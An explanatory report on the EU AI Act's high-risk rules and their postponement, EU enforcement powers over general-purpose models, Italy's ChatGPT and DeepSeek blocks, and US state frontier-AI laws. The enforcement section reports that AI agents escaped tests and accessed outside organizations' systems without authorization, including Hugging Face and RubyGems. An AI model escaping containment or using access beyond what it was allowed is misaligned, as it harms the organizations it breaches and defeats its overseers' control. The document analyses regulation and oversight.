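Live facial recognition systems that police use lawfully still count as high-risk under the AI Act. So does software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or helps decide asylum claims. A company may sell such a system in the EU only if the system meets requirements for design, testing and documentation. The company also remains responsible for the system after the sale. Medical devices are regulated in a similar way.

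None of these requirements apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026. On July 27, the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also banned nudification apps, entered into force and postponed the date to December 2, 2027.

### Two ways into the tier

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, elevators and toys. The product must also be of a kind that an outside body must assess before sale. Software that looks for tumors in medical scans is a typical example.

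A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists about 25 uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Small differences decide whether a system is in the tier, as examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make clear:

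| Area | High-risk | Outside the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Picking people out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database | Following someone through a crowd by their red scarf |
| Education | Deciding whom a school admits | Sorting applications by the grade applied for |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Promoting a company as a good place to work, without a vacancy |
| Credit | Scoring a person | Scoring a company from its accounts |
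| Law enforcement | Assessing for the police whether someone will reoffend | An accounting firm's own legally required checks for money laundering |
| Migration | Assessing the risk that a visa applicant poses | Scanning visa files and putting them in fixed folders |

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. Splitting it up does not exempt it either, because the Commission treats several modules or AI agents as one system if together they influence a decision about a person.

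The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. Like the guidelines on prohibited practices, it will not be binding.

### How a provider can assess itself out

Article 6(3) offers an exit from Annex III, though not from the rules for products. A provider may treat its system as not high-risk if the system is meant to do one of four things:

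- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in it
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions

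The provider makes this judgment itself and needs nobody's agreement, but it must write down its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database. If a national authority later finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, the authority can demand compliance and fine the provider.

The exemption's obvious weakness is that a company deciding in its own favor saves money immediately and may never be inspected. But the exemption is narrow, because a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's performance, reliability, health or similar traits. Most software for making decisions about people does this, so the exemption mainly covers clerical tools.

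### What a provider must do before the sale

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete these steps:

1. **Risk management:** identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them and test the result. This continues for as long as the system is in use.
2. **Data quality:** use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and check them for bias.
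3. **Documentation:** describe how the system works and how it meets the requirements, keep the file for ten years and write instructions for the customer.
4. **Logging:** build the system so that it automatically records events, which lets investigators trace what went wrong.
5. **Human oversight:** design the system so that the person in charge can understand its output, override it and stop it.
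6. **Accuracy and security:** reach a suitable level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and protect the system against errors and attacks.
7. **Quality management:** set up written procedures and assign responsibility for all of the above.
8. **Conformity assessment:** check that the system meets the requirements, or have an outside body check it, and sign a declaration.
9. **Registration:** for the uses in Annex III, enter the system in a database, usually the EU's.

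After the sale, the provider has to monitor the system and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

Who carries out the conformity assessment depends on the kind of system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in a product under Annex I | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often an outside body |

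In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, the provider checks its own system's compliance, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and starts selling. It doesn't need an authority's permission first, as it would under a licensing system, but the authority can later ask for the documents and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. Fines for violating the provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

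Self-assessment means companies don't have to wait for outside bodies to check their products. This helps because member states have been slow to set up the system for appointing those bodies. But a discriminatory hiring tool can reach the market with complete paperwork, and the first person outside the company to notice the discrimination may be a rejected applicant.

### One tool from classification to market

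Suppose a small company develops software that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a list of the best five candidates. Recruitment is in Annex III, and the European Commission's draft includes an almost identical tool as a high-risk example. The tool is still high-risk if recruiters can overrule the list, because the list is a main basis for their decision.

The company can't use the exemption either, because its software scores candidates. Scoring goes beyond preparatory work, such as converting CVs into one format or sorting degrees into standard categories. It is also profiling, because it evaluates personal traits.

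The company therefore has to follow the steps above. Checking the data may well be the hardest, because software trained on past hiring decisions can learn to rank women or people with disabilities lower. The company also has to build a way for recruiters to see and correct a bad ranking. It then does its own assessment of the tool, signs the declaration and registers the tool before selling it.

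The employer who buys the tool has duties too. It must assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

How much this costs is uncertain. A frequently repeated figure is about €29,300 per system a year, which appears, for example, in 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, an article on a Korean news site. It matches a 2021 study that the Brussels think tank CEPS led for the Commission. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, the study estimated:

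| Requirement | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. It assumes the company did none of this work before, although any serious developer already tests its software for accuracy. The study also estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, more than the tool itself. A company with only one product can't spread that cost over many, as a large company can.

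When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it gave much lower estimates of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It counted human oversight separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the system's users. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a higher range to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.

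All of these are forecasts, since no provider has yet had to comply. If the CV tool had 100 customers, €29,277 a year would come to about €293 per customer, which few employers would notice. With three customers, it would be nearly €10,000 each, and the company might not launch the tool.

### How the dates slipped

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, it requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no number. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and the law presumes that a provider who follows an official standard meets the requirements that standard covers. Without standards, a company has to work out for itself what is enough.

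The Commission asked Europe's two main standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's research service, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson replied there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank head who had written an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, called for a halt to the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. On November 19 the Commission proposed a delay after all.

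More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had already objected to the wider package of changes to EU digital law, which they saw as a historic retreat on digital rights. The companies had a strong case on the missing standards, because it is unfair to fine them for failing to meet standards that aren't finished. But the delay means people must wait another sixteen months for protection from software for hiring, welfare and policing, which lawmakers had decided could seriously harm them.

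The Commission wanted to tie the start to the standards. The duties would have applied six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready for the uses in Annex III, and twelve months after for products, with a final date for each. Parliament preferred certainty. In March 2026 its members voted for fixed dates by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, as reported in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law has fixed dates:

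| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

In the amendment's preamble, EU lawmakers wrote that they postponed the rules because of delays in preparing the standards and setting up the national authorities. Tying the start date to the standards would have spared companies from complying without them, but it would also have let slow standards committees, which include many company employees, delay the law. With a fixed date, companies may again face the rules before the standards exist. By October 2026 the standards organizations had published only one standard, on quality management. If most of the others are still missing in late 2027, companies will have the same good argument for another delay.

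### What else changed

The European Union's amending regulation also altered the tier itself:

- **Safety components:** AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- **Machinery:** AI in machines now comes under the EU's machinery law instead of most of the AI Act. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements there by August 2, 2028.
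- **Overlapping rules:** by August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicated parts of the AI Act.
- **Smaller companies:** they may use a simplified documentation form, and small and medium-sized ones can also have simpler quality management. Companies slightly above that size get lower maximum fines.
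- **Bias checks:** employers and other users of high-risk systems, not just providers, may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.
- **Exempted systems:** providers that assess themselves out under Article 6(3) still have to register, but their entry no longer has to summarize why the system qualifies.

The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for exempted systems. Registration remains, so journalists and researchers can still see who claims an exemption. Without the summary, however, they will find it much harder to spot a doubtful claim, and only the authorities can demand the full reasoning.

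Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo is right that the list of duties for a typical Annex III system is almost unchanged, so the CV company will have to do nearly the same work, but later.

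A company that launches a high-risk AI system early enough may never have to meet the requirements. The rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. Once a company has lawfully sold a single copy before that date, it can keep selling the same model without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but private employers could use an old CV-screening tool indefinitely. The postponement gives companies sixteen more months to bring such systems to market and a reason not to redesign them afterward.

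### Does the tier slow anything?

So far the tier can have slowed companies only because they were preparing for its rules or were unsure about them. Several well-known AI products reached Europe late, but their makers attributed the delays to other laws. Google delayed its Bard chatbot in 2023 after questions from Ireland's data protection authority, and Apple held back its AI features in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Neither product was a high-risk system of the kind Annex III describes. These delays suggest that EU rules can postpone a launch by months, but they aren't evidence of the high-risk tier's effect.

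How much the high-risk tier could slow AI depends on how many systems it covers. In 2021 the Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI examined 106 systems used in companies and found that 18% were clearly high-risk and 42% clearly not. It could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share of this sample, which doesn't represent the whole market, could be anywhere from 18 to 58%. The Commission has since drafted guidelines on classification, but for many companies the uncertainty may be a bigger obstacle than the work of complying. The law firm Gowling WLG warns that a company that wrongly classifies its system as high-risk takes on needless costs and may miss its market, while one that wrongly leaves it out of the tier risks fines.

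Estimates for the whole economy are much less reliable. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, calculated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth. Its estimate built on the CEPS study, whose researchers replied that people were misreading their figures, because the 17% applied only to high-risk systems at companies with no existing safeguards.

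Small companies will most likely launch fewer tools for hiring, credit and education, or launch them later, while large companies absorb the cost. Some of the tools that never launch would have been useful, and others would have been the badly tested ones that the rules are meant to stop. Nobody will be able to measure the balance between the two before 2028.

### Why frontier models mostly escape

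The high-risk classification depends on how an AI system is meant to be used, not on its training compute or capability. A small model that takes minutes to train is high-risk if a bank uses it to score loan applicants. A model that cost a billion dollars and can find security holes in other companies' software is high-risk only if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III or for a safety role in a regulated product. The tier also does not cover a model that a laboratory uses only to speed up its own research, because the Act excludes research and development before release and Annex III does not list AI research.

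The draft guidelines could still affect products built on frontier models. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. A line in the terms of service ruling out recruitment would not be enough if the company's advertising showed recruiters ranking CVs with the chatbot.

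A developer in that position can either meet the requirements for the chatbot or clearly exclude hiring, credit and the other listed uses in all its materials. If it excludes them but an employer sets the chatbot up to rank applicants anyway, the employer can legally become the provider and take on the duties. Neither choice requires the developer to train a smaller model or wait before training the next one. The developer might lose some sales in sensitive fields because of the tier, but that is unlikely to matter much to a company that also sells to programmers, scientists and the general public.

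The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add another kind of hiring software, but not the training of a dangerous model. A separate chapter of the Act covers the most capable models and applies to the companies that make them.

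## EU rules for general-purpose models and the power to withdraw one

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI systems by their intended use. It had no rules for models without a single intended use, such as one that can write poems, debug software and discuss symptoms. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thousands of companies were soon building products on a handful of models. A company that builds a tutoring app on another firm's model can't inspect the training data or repair a fault in the model. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a scholarly note on the Act, links the late addition of rules for models to the rapid spread of generative AI.

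### Resistance from France, Germany and Italy

In June 2023, Parliament voted for duties that covered all foundation models, but by the autumn negotiators were moving toward stricter duties for only the most powerful ones. At a meeting on November 10, French, German and Italian officials rejected any binding rules for models, and Parliament's representatives left two hours early. The three governments then circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish descriptions of what their models can do and follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

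France and Germany each had a national AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, and warned that the Act could kill the company. The governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. That argument is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, but much less so for a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack, because the attacker may use the model directly.

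The December 2023 deal put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier duties on the most capable, using a compute threshold far above that of any model Mistral had then released. The member states approved the deal on February 2, 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the argument that lighter rules would keep European AI independent.

### The 10^25 presumption

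Article 51 of the AI Act creates a category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A training run on 30,000 H100-class chips would exceed that threshold in about ten days. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025.

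A developer may train a model of any size but takes on duties once the model crosses the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and the Act's preamble calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve and for supplementing it with benchmarks.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

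The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of these articles, lists the criteria, which include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

### The duties of providers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers escape some of this, but not if their model poses a systemic risk. Article 55 adds four duties for models in that category:

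- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from its development
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The duties are broad, and a code of practice is serving in place of technical standards, which do not yet exist.

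### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and covers four main dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

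A company that signs the safety chapter must write down in advance what level of risk it would accept. It defines risk tiers, usually by what a model can do, and includes at least one that its models have not yet reached. It then tests each new model against the tiers with a margin for error, normally with help from outside evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report before release.

The code goes further than Article 55 by committing signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks and assess them again, and if necessary hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. This conditional halt covers development as well as release. But the company sets the risk tiers and decides whether its model has reached one, much as Anthropic does under its own scaling policy. The AI Office can see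 the company's full reasoning and object to it, which outsiders usually can't do.

The code also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta still has the same legal duties as Google, but less certainty about how to meet them. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a reprint of the provisions, a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission other adequate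 means of compliance.

### From an alert to a recall

The Commission alone enforces the rules for models, mostly through its AI Office. It can remove a model from the EU market, and the full route there has five steps:

1. **Alert.** A panel of 60 independent scientists warns the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category.
2. **Request for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission demands documents and answers by a deadline. The request must state its purpose and the fines for false or incomplete replies.
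3. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office or experts it appoints can test the model through its programming interface or examine the source code. Draft procedural rules also provided for access to the weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.
4. **Dialogue.** The AI Office can discuss its concerns with the provider first. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the matter.
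5. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can request compliance or risk reduction, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can skip steps, for instance by sending questions without first receiving an alert. Under Article 93, it may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For the harsher remedy of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, the article requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would still want strong evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and the company could challenge them in court. The Act's preamble also gives providers procedural rights from EU product law, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before a decision.

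The Commission can fine a company for ignoring what Article 93 calls a "request". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

A company that runs its model on its own servers could cut off European customers within hours, but a withdrawal would not remove existing copies of published weights. In both cases, the model would remain available outside the EU. Article 93 does not let the Commission order the developer to stop training a successor.

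### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission could not enforce the duties until a year after they began. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that, in July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the scientists' alerts in the meantime. But it appointed the panel only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to issue alerts for ten of the twelve months.

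The powers took effect on August 2, 2026. On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received the requests. The questions covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

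In a series of accidents over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. On September 11, a Commission spokesperson told providers it was "high time" to get their house in order and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

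OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The scientific panel contributed questions. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the company had changed since (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

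Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. It has not announced a fine or the withdrawal of any model.

The Commission found one apparent breach but did not open a case. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Such reports matter a great deal to a regulator that can't watch the laboratories directly, and the AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person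 team*), little more than one for each provider questioned in August.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points to another difficulty. After an incident, a company can say it has shut down the model involved and now uses a different one, so a withdrawal would achieve little. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out what they could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company has solved its safety problems.

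### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, so the law is clear for a model on sale and much less so for one that its developer keeps to itself:

| What the developer does | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to the model in the EU | Yes |
| Uses the model in its own chatbot and offers that in the EU | Yes, because this counts as placing the model on the market |
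| Tests the model before a planned EU release | Disputed |
| Uses the model only internally, to help build its successor | Disputed |
| Offers the model only outside the EU | Generally no |

The case against the Commission relies on the text of the Act, which defines a model's "provider" as whoever places it on the market and, in Article 2, excludes research, testing and development before that point. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' reporting, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service by losing control of it.

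The Commission maintains that the duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of its large pretraining run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it mentions risks from a model's development. A company could hardly assess those risks properly if its duties began only at release.

Both sides can also cite the same paragraph of the preamble. It exempts a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence calls for models with systemic risk always to be subject to the relevant obligations. A broad reading of that sentence would cover even a model that nobody outside the company can use. A preamble only helps to interpret a law, though, and can't override its articles.

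A Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." If a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face, the Act becomes enforceable. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why officials want to act, but the Act applies when a model is made available on the market, and it is not clear that breaking into a company with European customers meets that condition. Article 2 also covers "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial, so an escape does not fit well there either.

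The Commission's case is strongest for a model that the company later sells in the EU. The Commission can then ask whether the company assessed and reduced the risks that arose during development, without claiming general authority over research. For a model that never goes on sale, Scannell's reading fits the articles better, though only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

The gap matters because a developer could sell its second-best model in Europe while using a stronger one at home to speed up research. Several companies reportedly have such models. The Code of Practice restricts signatories' development as well as sales, but it is voluntary and signatories use it to show compliance with Article 55, so its reach depends on how the same dispute is resolved. Even if the Commission won in court, withdrawal would have no effect on a model that was never on the market, so the Commission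 would have to rely on fines and requests for safer development.

### How Italy blocked ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy restricted access to ChatGPT in 2023, before the AI Act became law. On March 30, ten days after a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its main grounds were that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, lacked a legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and had no system for checking users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. OpenAI blocked access from Italy within about a day.

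In April the authority set conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to training on their data, help them correct or erase false information, and introduce age checks. ChatGPT came back on April 28, after four weeks. OpenAI did not have to train a new model or make the existing one less capable.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries to study how quickly people adapted to the block. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time. A national block on a popular model can therefore have an immediate effect that does not last long in practice.

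In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, long after OpenAI had made the changes needed to lift the block.

The authority moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On January 28 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, with no end date and no list of conditions like the one OpenAI had received. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so people in Italy could still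 run the model on their own computers or use it through other companies.

Both orders were quick because data protection law lets an authority stop the processing of personal data immediately in urgent cases and investigate afterward. In 2023 OpenAI also had no office in the EU, so Italy could act alone. Since February 2024 the company has provided its European service from Ireland, whose regulator now normally takes the lead. Other regulators can still adopt urgent measures for up to three months. The Commission's powers under the AI Act are slower to use, but they can remove a model from all 27 countries at once and they address dangers such as cyberattacks that have little to do with privacy. Data protection law also offers little help with models kept inside a laboratory, because they have no customers whose data a regulator could block the company from using.

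## US state laws on frontier models, from SB 1047 to Illinois SB 315

California can regulate most of the leading American laboratories where they work, while the EU can regulate them mostly because they want to sell there. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have let a court stop the release of a dangerous model, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have adopted since then mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents.

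### SB 1047 and its conditional halt

California's Senate Bill 1047 passed the State Assembly by 48 votes to 16 in August 2024 and then the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also applied to companies that adapted someone else's covered model if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

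The duties followed the life of a model:

1. **Before training**, the developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The protocol had to describe when the developer would do so.
2. **Before release**, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one.
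3. **Afterward**, it had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting largely on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

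The bill's central provision would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also could not have used the model for anything except training and testing it, so a laboratory could not have used a dangerous model to write the code for its successor. Whether the EU's AI Act covers that case is disputed.

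Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk first. If the attorney general disagreed, he could have sued and asked a judge for an injunction. Training a dangerous model would not in itself have been illegal, but starting without a safety protocol or the ability to shut the model down would have been, and a judge could have stopped that too.

The attorney general could also have sought damages. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, he could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

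### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

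The first objection is a reason to cover more models, as California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto* points out, and lawmakers could have extended the bill later. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe at all that Newsom really thought the bill was too narrow. The second objection, like the one France, Germany and Italy raised against EU rules for models, applies better to hiring software than to a model that can help with a cyberattack. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and current and former employees of AI companies had told Newsom that it was feasible to test the most powerful models for severe harms.

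Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how they are used. Whatever he thought of size thresholds in 2024, he was willing to accept one in a law with no provision for a halt.

### What replaced it

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more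 than $1 billion in damage.

They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law therefore covers unreleased models, but it only requires developers to report information about them. It also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

New York came closer to keeping a provision that could halt a model. The RAISE Act, as lawmakers passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban also covered much of a company's own use of such a model. The attorney general could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

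Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole text with a near copy of California's law. This removed the ban on unsafe release and the power to seek an injunction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the amendment's three changes as a new revenue test, lower fines and a later start, but does not mention this removal.

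Lawmakers could have made the "unreasonable risk" standard more precise instead of deleting it. Hochul had a point about specificity, since the phrase gives developers no numerical threshold and a jury might judge a risk differently from an engineer. But courts apply standards of reasonableness to drivers, doctors and drug makers every day.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with SB 315, which requires an annual outside audit. Neither of the other two states requires one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The public gets a redacted report, while the auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and forbid copying.

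| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, plus some cheaper models trained from them | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Bar on unsafe release | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
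| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
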